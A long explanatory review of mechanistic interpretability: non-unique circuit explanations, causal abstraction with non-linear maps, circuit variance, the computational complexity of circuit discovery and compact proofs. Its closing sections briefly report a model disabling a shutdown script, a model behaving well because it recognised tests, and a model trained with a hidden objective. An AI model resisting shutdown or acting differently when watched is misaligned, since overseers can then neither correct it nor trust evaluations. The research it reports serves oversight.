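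The first exclusive-or network, with y = h1 − 2·h2, can be read in at least two ways. In the logical reading, h1 > 0 means "at least one input is on" (OR), h2 > 0 means "both are on" (AND), and the output is "OR but not AND". In the arithmetic reading, h1 is the sum of the inputs, h2 is the carry, and the output is the sum minus twice the carry.

Swapping activations between inputs doesn't distinguish between these readings. Across the four inputs, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and h2 takes the values 0 and 1, so swaps can produce six combinations. To compare the logical reading with the network, we count any output above 0.5 as "yes".

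| h1 | h2 | y | Sum minus twice the carry | Is y above 0.5? | OR but not AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | No | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

Both readings are right every time, even about the three combinations that never occur in the intact network. They don't conflict, because the logical reading is a coarser version of the arithmetic one. The sum and the carry determine OR and AND, but after a swap OR and AND don't always determine the sum, because OR is on both when the sum is 1 and when it is 2.

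### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for explanations that do conflict. They called two explanations incompatible if both account for the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned exclusive-or perfectly. It was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

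Some researchers find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. To imitate them, Méloux and colleagues ran each sub-network on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, treating a low range of its activations as 0 and a high range as 1. They accepted a reading if each gate's value followed from the values of the gates before it.

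The smaller exclusive-or network shows how such a search works. Dividing h1's activations between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and dividing them between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. h2 can only be an AND gate. Reading both neurons as AND gates fails because both would be at 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which need different outputs. Only reading h1 as OR and h2 as AND passes. Far more combinations passed in the larger network, where Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

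Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues did this with two algorithms for exclusive-or. They looked for groups of neurons that behaved exactly like an algorithm's variables when activations were swapped between inputs, the kind of test that causal abstraction requires. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network, and both algorithms had perfect placements.

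When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

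These counts probably include many near-duplicates, since adding a connection that never changes an answer to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Running a circuit on its own also tests only its faithfulness, so Wang and colleagues' test for completeness would probably rule out some of the 45,500 explanations. But the 159 placements had passed tests by intervention, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation did not single one out either.

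It is less clear how much this matters for large models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, the only part they could search. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests language models from three families on ordinary questions by trying every subset of a small group of neurons that researchers might report as responsible for an answer. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Uniqueness may therefore be a matter of degree and vary from one prompt to the next.

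### Mappings that can find almost any algorithm

The algorithm-first search depends on a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only simple maps, such as a rotation of a layer's axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when any reversible map is allowed.

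They proved that almost any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of almost any network that solves it, at least when the interventions use values that real inputs can produce. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
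4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

If a layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough map from the layer's activity to the algorithm's variables can recover the input and compute the value each variable would have. For an intervention on a variable, the map only has to supply some activity that makes the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. The map itself can therefore perform the computation that is attributed to the network.

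The second assumption fails in the first exclusive-or network. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activity, (1, 0), so no map can recover the value of x1 from that activity. Large networks seem to lose much less information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption, if we ignore the computer's rounding of numbers.

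Proving that such a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so the researchers also trained maps. They scored each by how often the network gave the algorithm's answer after an intervention. In judging whether two pairs have the same relation, linear maps had suggested that the algorithm's variables were easier to find in early layers than in the last one. This difference vanished with non-linear maps, which scored more than 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

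The results for choosing between names were more extreme. The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear, and uses it to pick the right name. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

The maps scored low on names missing from their training data, so they had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for the order of the names. This makes the theorem less of a threat in practice, since a researcher can hold back some names and check. But the maps did succeed on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split into training and test data would not have caught the problem.

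### Rival accounts of the same small networks

Most of the explanations in Méloux and colleagues' study came from an exhaustive search, and nobody had proposed them as the true explanation. Two research teams did propose different mechanisms for another kind of network. This network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to name the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. The rearrangements, together with the rule for combining them, form what mathematicians call a *group*. Addition modulo 113 is a simpler example.

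In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one rearrangement after the other. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. If the candidate is right, the matrices cancel, and the numbers on the diagonal of the product have the largest possible total. With one set of four-by-four matrices, that total is 4 for the right answer and 2 for an answer that is one swap away. Their proposal extends the rotation method for modular addition.

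In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues argued instead that the network sorts rearrangements into families called cosets. One such family contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. The inputs to a neuron cancel when the combined rearrangement, which is the right answer, belongs to that neuron's family. When it doesn't, the neuron becomes active and raises the scores of answers outside the family relative to those inside it. The right answer is therefore never in the family whose scores are lowered. Every wrong answer belongs to some family that doesn't contain the right answer, so at least one active neuron lowers its score relative to the right answer's.

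In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both groups had correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. The first group did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. The second group's description fit many choices of weights, including some that would give wrong answers, and omitted the output biases.

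Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights. The matrices rearrange a small set of points, and each circuit has neurons for every ordered pair of points. Their main example has five points, so the circuit needs at least 25 neurons. This explains why networks in the earlier work learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another. The less common set needs ten points and therefore at least 100 neurons. The new account also includes the earlier ones, because a neuron's weights have the new structure exactly when they have both the matrix property and the coset property.

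To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned explanations into computer programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every question. A good explanation lets the program check fewer cases. For example, if the explanation implies that a neuron treats 24 rearrangements alike, the program needs to check only one of them. The program must also account for every difference between the real weights and the explanation, so a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee.

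They tested 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. Checking all 14,400 questions took an average of 2.20 seconds per network. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed no level of accuracy for roughly half, and many of these networks differed from the account in specific ways. The program based on cosets guaranteed no level of accuracy for any network.

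A guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a program, and their version may have been needlessly pessimistic. Their evidence about interventions is more worrying. Stander and colleagues had intervened on their networks and got results that agreed with the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. So the original results are only weak evidence for the account, even though different results could have counted against it.

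The two accounts looked like rivals because both were incomplete, and it is encouraging that researchers could combine them by studying the weights more closely. But the network was small and its task was known, and Wu and colleagues still claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

### Different data, different circuits

Researchers studying language models can rarely compare complete accounts. They usually run a program that scores each connection and keeps the highest-scoring ones, and the result depends on the prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds of variation with different causes.

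One source of variation is drawing a new sample of similar prompts. The researchers compared circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, would score 50/150, or 0.33. With a better method of scoring connections, circuits from different samples overlapped as much or more, so part of this variation came from the earlier method.

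Faithfulness scores also vary between prompts, and can be terrible for some even when the circuit does well on average. This is mostly because the score divides the circuit's shift in preference by the whole model's, which can be very small. Suppose changing a prompt shifts the model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The shifts differ by only 0.2, but the circuit's is 21 times the model's, an error of 2,000%. The researchers found that the worst scores usually came from prompts on which the model's preference hardly changed.

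Rephrasing the prompts caused a more serious kind of variation. When GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb in different types of sentence, the circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no connections. The same broad pattern appeared for choosing names and comparing numbers. The variation remained in weight-sparse transformers. Circuits for different phrasings overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

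Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show how averaging over prompts can hide such differences. They mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object was in which box, and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means a full match with the model. Circuits found separately for each task scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from only one of the two separate circuits, even though it looked like one good explanation.

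They then varied the prompts within a single task, such as by using three people instead of two, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, on a task about boxes, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

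A model may have several mechanisms for what people consider one task, and the circuits found may correctly describe different ones. If so, these results don't show that the evidence leaves the mechanism open. To allow for this possibility, Rai and colleagues group prompts that seem to use similar connections before looking for a circuit, and treat the groups as hypotheses. Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would help predict the effects of an intervention, but it would make the claim that one circuit performs the whole task true by definition.

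### Why interventions and learned features can mislead

The choice of experiment can also change which circuit we find, even if the prompts stay the same. Suppose that either of two attention heads is enough to produce an answer. If we spoil either head on a normal prompt, the other still gives the answer, so neither seems to matter. If we restore either head's normal activity on a spoiled prompt, the answer returns, so both seem to matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when every part is needed, spoiling finds all the parts but restoring finds only the output. It also cites parallel pathways of this kind in Llama-2 7B, where several circuits write the answer at the same time.

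When part of a network is deleted, later parts can also partly make up for it. This is called *self-repair*, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example. If deleting a head removes 2 points from the right answer's score but other heads then add 1.5, the observed effect is only 0.5. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda in which the amount of self-repair varied from one input to another, so adding a constant can't correct for it. Similarly, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers.

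An intervention can even create an effect along a route that the network doesn't normally use. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that patching a direction in a network's activity can produce this kind of *localisation illusion*. In an invented example, neuron u is 1 when a name is female and 0 when it is male, but it has no effect on the answer. Neuron v would affect the answer if it were active, but it is always 0. Someone looking for gender might patch the direction that increases u and v equally. Patching from a female name, where (u, v) is (1, 0), to a male name, where it is (0, 0), changes the male name's activity to (0.5, 0.5). Now v is active and the answer changes, although neither neuron carries gender to the output in the normal network.

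*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose such assumptions, and lists the absence of dormant parallel circuits as one that patching relies on. According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov's group that the method in question still lets people predict and control the model. This is a fair defence if the goal is control, but it doesn't answer the objection if the goal is to find out how the unmodified network works, because v takes part only after someone intervenes.

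When a circuit's parts are learned features, the problem starts before researchers intervene on the model. Hu and colleagues describe evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same model, even when the features together cover the same parts of its activity. In a layer with two neurons, for example, one autoencoder might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The two pairs share no direction, but either can describe every pattern of activity in the layer. A circuit built from these features would have different parts depending on which autoencoder researchers trained.

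### Ways to narrow the choice

A natural response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps tracked a model's ability during training more closely than non-linear maps did. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and researchers who look only for linear representations may miss non-linear ones.

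Linear maps can also find false pathways. In one test in *Parasite Features* (2026), a linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the maps to simple ones would not guarantee a unique answer either, because Méloux and colleagues found their 159 placements using groups of single neurons, without rotating any axes.

The two readings of the exclusive-or network agree on every swap, but testing their predictions on new inputs can distinguish them. The inputs 0.2 and 0.2 give h1 = 0.4, h2 = 0 and y = 0.4. Under the logical reading, the output should be "yes", because h1 is above zero, but the actual output is below 0.5. The arithmetic reading correctly predicts 0.4. It needs a correction too, because for the inputs 0.9 and 0.9 the supposed carry is 0.8. A better description of h2 is "the amount by which the sum exceeds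 1".

This kind of test works best when researchers choose one for which the candidates predict different results. In mice preparing a movement, for example, activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. Each side might maintain the plan alone, both might hold separate copies, or the two might depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe how Nuo Li and others briefly silenced one side and found that its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. The two sides therefore seem partly independent, but each can restore the other.

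Some explanations will agree on every test that researchers can run in practice. To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose further criteria from the philosophy of science and regard three as the most important. The first is simplicity, although they note that different measures of it, such as the number of parts, the length of the description and the length of the shortest equivalent program, can favour different explanations. The second is fruitfulness, or success on data that the explanation was not designed to fit. The third is being hard to vary, which means that any small change that improved either accuracy or simplicity would worsen the other by more.

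By these standards, Wu and colleagues' account of the group networks is better than its predecessors, since it explains why one set of matrices was rarer and allows shorter proofs of accuracy. (Jaburi helped write both papers, so this is not an independent endorsement.) The standards are less useful for the name circuit. Including its backup heads makes the account more complete but also more complicated, and researchers have no agreed way to weigh completeness against simplicity.

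Hu and colleagues propose five principles for reasoning from experiments to mechanisms, plus a preliminary one, numbered zero, about measurement. They expect researchers to revisit earlier questions as evidence comes in. The table applies the principles to the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

| Principle | Question to ask | The name circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | Would another method or score give the same result? | Partly unknown. The results depend on how researchers remove heads. |
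| 1. Object of explanation | Are these the right parts? | Uncertain. The account covers attention heads and leaves out the MLPs. |
| 2. Use of information | Does the network use what it represents? | Yes, for the position signal. Changing it changes the answer. |
| 3. Causal role | What does each part do? | Good evidence for the name movers, weaker for some other heads. |
| 4. Organisation | How do the parts depend on one another? | Path patching traced the main routes, but some combined removals had effects that nobody can explain. |
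| 5. Invariance | What stays the same under other conditions? | Doubtful. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues found no pair of variants whose circuits worked in both directions. |

The principles help researchers find weak points in an account, but they don't set how much evidence is enough or guarantee that only one account will satisfy them. The fifth principle is the most promising response to unstable circuits. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the heads that carried it out changed. Researchers could then be more confident about the algorithm than about any list of heads. This only partly satisfies someone who holds the component requirement, because each model still needs its own account of which components carry out the algorithm.

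Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there has to be one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without having to decide which level is the real one, and the best division depends on what they want to predict or change. If one autoencoder finds a single feature where another finds several narrower ones, neither has to be wrong.

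This is the right reply when one explanation is a coarser version of another, as in the exclusive-or network. It doesn't apply to two circuits at the same level in which different connections do the same work. Suppose engineers want to remove a dangerous ability from a model and find a circuit that reproduces it perfectly. If a second circuit in the model can also produce the ability on its own, deleting the first will leave the ability intact. If the first circuit works only when they isolate it, deleting it may not affect the ability.

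## Whether a complete circuit explanation can be found, and whether it is needed

To be sure of removing a dangerous ability from a model, engineers would have to find every circuit that can produce it. Méloux and colleagues could try every possible circuit because the network in their main example had only six hidden neurons. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads, and the number of possible sets of heads has 347 digits. That is too many to try, so researchers need a method that skips nearly all of the candidates without missing any that can produce the ability.

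### How hard the search is

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) turned the aims of circuit research into precise problems and studied how much computation each one takes. In the basic problem, someone is given a multi-layer perceptron M, an input x and a number u, and must find a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on x, C(x) = M(x), or report that none exists.

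Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network (as its square or cube, for example). Such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that computer scientists have worked on for decades, and most of them doubt that it exists. For a network of 100 neurons, a method that takes n² steps would take 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ would take about 10³⁰.

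That version of the problem is easier because the circuit has to match the network on only one input. If it has to match on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit is hard, because the check must show that the two never differ. A network that takes 50 on-or-off values has about 10¹⁵ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the every-input version belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. They think this partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on one dataset and fail on other inputs.

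The table shows some of the other problems they studied. "Easy" means that a polynomial method exists.

| What researchers look for | On given inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the network's output on its own | Hard | Harder |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A small set of neurons that, when patched, produces another input's output | Hard | Hard |
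| A small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Easy | Unknown |
| A circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without | Easy | Unknown |

Even when the smallest circuit has few neurons, there are many candidates to search, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from 1,000. For some hard problems, mathematicians have found methods whose running time grows explosively only with a quantity that stays small in practice. Adolfi and colleagues proved that such a method is unlikely to exist for this problem, whether that quantity is the size of the circuit, the number of layers or the largest weight. They also considered five kinds of approximation, such as accepting a circuit a few neurons larger than the smallest or using a method that is right with high probability, and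 found that none of them makes the search feasible.

### What practical methods find

The last problem in the table is close to what researchers already solve. Suppose we list a network's neurons in any order and remove them one by one from the top. The network works at the start and fails once all of them are gone, so at some point removing a single neuron makes it fail. We can find one such neuron by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the part of the list where the network goes from working to failing. For 1,000 neurons this takes about ten tests. This gives us a working circuit and one neuron that it needs, but the rest of the circuit's neurons may be unnecessary.

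Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit *quasi-minimal*. A program that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 goes through a model's components one at a time and removes those it can without changing the model's behaviour much. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the program runs too fast to be solving the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why the circuits it finds can be useful but still contain superfluous parts.

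Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality using a toy network with six parts. If ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, the parts compute

v1 = x2, v2 = x1, v3 = x1, v4 = x1 ⊕ x2, v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2

The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is simply x2.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | All six parts (v1 is needed, v6 is always 0) |
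| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 still works if we remove v2 and v3 together, but testing one part at a time would never reveal this. The last two circuits share no parts, although neither has any unnecessary ones.

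Hadad and colleagues also used software for verifying neural networks to prove that a circuit agrees with its model throughout a region of inputs. For a chosen image and a small distance ε, they require

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of the image

where f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the model's output, and δ is the largest difference they will accept. Circuits that came from testing samples did much worse, because tiny changes to the input could break the agreement. The new circuits have real guarantees, but only near chosen images, and in vision models that are standard test cases for verification software.

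### Why the worst case may not be typical

A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in most cases that arise in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a parallel from 1992, when Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights would let a network with two hidden units and one output classify a given set of examples correctly. People still train networks with billions of weights, partly because they use more neurons than they need and accept some errors.

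Circuit researchers also accept some error. The name circuit in GPT-2 small recovers 87% of the model's performance, whereas the basic problem requires the circuit's output to match the model's exactly. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying approximate outputs in later work, but warn that allowing them may not make the problems easier. Researchers can also translate some of the NP-complete problems into a standard form for which good general-purpose software exists.

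Trained networks might have some structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence is against this, because existing methods often find conflicting or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, since methods can also find conflicting circuits because the prompts differ or because attention heads compensate for one another.

In his essay for The Transmitter, Gershman concludes from results of this kind that the "complexity barriers" to understanding circuits are insurmountable. He writes that in the worst case the number of interventions needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and that settling for an approximate understanding doesn't help. "Insurmountable" is stronger than the proofs justify, and Adolfi and colleagues say their results should not paralyse the field. But better instruments would not remove the difficulty. *Resource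 demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that finding a circuit, even approximately, stays hard for researchers who have a complete map of a network and can observe and change anything in it.

A circuit can meet the component requirement without being the smallest one, so a mechanist could accept some superfluous neurons. But the circuit must cover the whole capacity, and the results on coverage are more discouraging, because even checking that a circuit is correct on every input can be hard.

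### Whether people could follow the circuit

A successful search could still produce a circuit that nobody can understand. In 1962 the social scientist Herbert Simon proposed that people can understand many complicated systems because these systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups.

In a building with two insulated rooms, temperature differences within each room might halve every minute, while the difference between the rooms shrinks by 1% a minute. After ten minutes, only 0.1% of the differences within each room would remain, compared with 90% of the difference between the rooms. We could study one room for a few minutes while ignoring the other, and over several hours we would need only each room's average temperature. Coward's modular hierarchy depends on the same kind of separation.

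The evidence that trained networks are nearly decomposable is mixed. In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues measured how well networks divide into groups of neurons with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. Trained networks usually divided better than untrained ones, and often better than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The same year, Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for particular functions and found that common networks fail to reuse them, so a network may learn the same operation twice. In 2023 Michael Lepori and colleagues found that image and language models often handle parts of a task with separate subnetworks, and that removing one can leave the others working. These results show some modularity, but a network can divide better than chance without being nearly decomposable. The design of transformers is another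 obstacle, since every layer reads from and adds to the same running total.

Arithmetic is an example of a capacity that researchers have analyzed without finding a short algorithm. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found small sets of neurons that account for most of several language models' accuracy on simple sums. Each neuron follows a crude rule, such as becoming active when one of the numbers is in a certain range, and raises the scores of certain answers. To simplify, suppose that for 47 + 38 one neuron adds a point to every answer from 80 to 89 and another adds a point to every answer that ends in 5. Then 85 gets two points and every other answer gets at most one. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

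Their account identifies components with tested roles, so it meets much of the component requirement. But it is a long list, and we can infer little about one half from the other. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn that explanations at the finest scale may be infeasible for large models. They recommend using theories of what a system computes to guide the search for its parts. Neuroscientists, for instance, had long known which brain circuits are involved in speech, but they understood each part's role much better after proposing the steps of the computation. This advice helps less with a bag of heuristics, because there may be no neat sequence of steps to propose.

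### Shorter proofs as a test of understanding

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues compared explanations of the group networks by the proofs of accuracy each made possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had introduced this measure of understanding on a simpler task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

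The models have one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 20, 17, 5 and 19, the head puts about 76% of its attention on 20, 22% on 19 and 2% on 17, so 20 gets the highest score.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proofs that used this explanation to different degrees. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. The table compares three of them.

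| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside of the model | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| The division of the model into separate paths | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| More of the explanation of what the paths do | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The second proof is so much shorter because it needs to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ of these, or about 262,000.

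Shorter proofs generally required more understanding but gave weaker guarantees. This is because the explanation is only approximately true, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model has 100 small unexplained terms, each able to raise or lower a score by 0.1. If the terms are independent, their total is typically about 1, but if we can't prove that they are, we have to allow for a total of 10. The guarantee may then be worthless even though the model nearly always gets the right answer. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained errors a central obstacle. But explanations that matched the model more closely gave better guarantees, as we should expect from a measure of understanding.

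Progress beyond small, well-defined tasks has been slow. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, the largest model that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The Alignment Forum post *AlgZoo* says that understanding models with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy before anyone fully understands a large language model.

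The modular-addition network has far more parameters than any of these, so size isn't the only thing that matters. Its task has a tidy mathematical structure that appears throughout the weights, and ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding. But language models are unlikely to have such tidy structure throughout, and the bag of heuristics suggests that even their arithmetic lacks it.

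### Whether to aim for complete understanding

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that mechanistic interpretability is misguided because neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists forecast storms without tracking molecules. A large model can take up a terabyte, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress it into an explanation a person could grasp. They prefer to study a model's representations directly, an approach Hendrycks had helped develop in the representation engineering paper.

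Explaining a whole model in one book would require extreme compression. A 300-page book holds about 600,000 characters, so an explanation of that length would be more than a million times shorter than the model. But much of a language model is probably stored facts, and we can explain how a model recalls facts without listing them all. The component requirement also applies to one capacity at a time. The argument is therefore stronger against explaining a whole model in one book than against explaining a single capacity, such as how the model chooses between two names.

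Some of the field's leaders have also given up on reverse-engineering networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had been disappointed by such attempts, including its own, and its reasons included superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and had expected classifiers built from their features to handle unfamiliar data better, but these classifiers mostly did not. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

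The team now starts from a practical problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. For example, its researchers didn't need a circuit to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

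Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the larger goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares shallow methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, without learning when it will break again. He argues that an understanding of why a method works is more likely to carry over to future models that are very different from today's. He also thinks progress is measurable. The name circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads with 64 channels each, while circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity in the weight-sparse models he helped to develop have about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because these are new models trained to be readable. But every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

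One commenter on Gao's post raised a difficulty that resembles the complexity results. To answer even a single question about a model with certainty, a person would have to know enough about the whole model to show that no hidden structure invalidates the answer. The commenter asked how the aim of researchers who settle for less than certainty differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter replied to the pragmatists that training a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the problem, and that deeper understanding might give developers better options. Gao says that full understanding might not be possible, and the first commenter wants ambitious projects to continue. The two disagree mostly about how much effort these projects deserve.

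### What interpretability has contributed so far

The clearest practical success in a developer's published assessment concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Google DeepMind describes how the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

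This important result didn't require a circuit. But the model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use may differ from 8%. Subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher, and the intervention might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. To choose between these results, researchers need a mechanistic account of what each direction does inside the model.

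Planting a known problem in a model makes it easier to tell whether a method for finding it works. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. These teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the team that failed had access to neither, so the exercise doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

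Anthropic later had AI agents try the same exercise. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Language models also describe far more features than people could label by hand. Google DeepMind reports that it has made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out. But describing features and running standard experiments are only part of circuit analysis. Testing whether an agent can discover a new circuit is harder, because the best-known circuits are in its training text, as with GPT-5 and the name circuit. An AI system also faces the same complexity barriers as a person, although it can try many more candidates.

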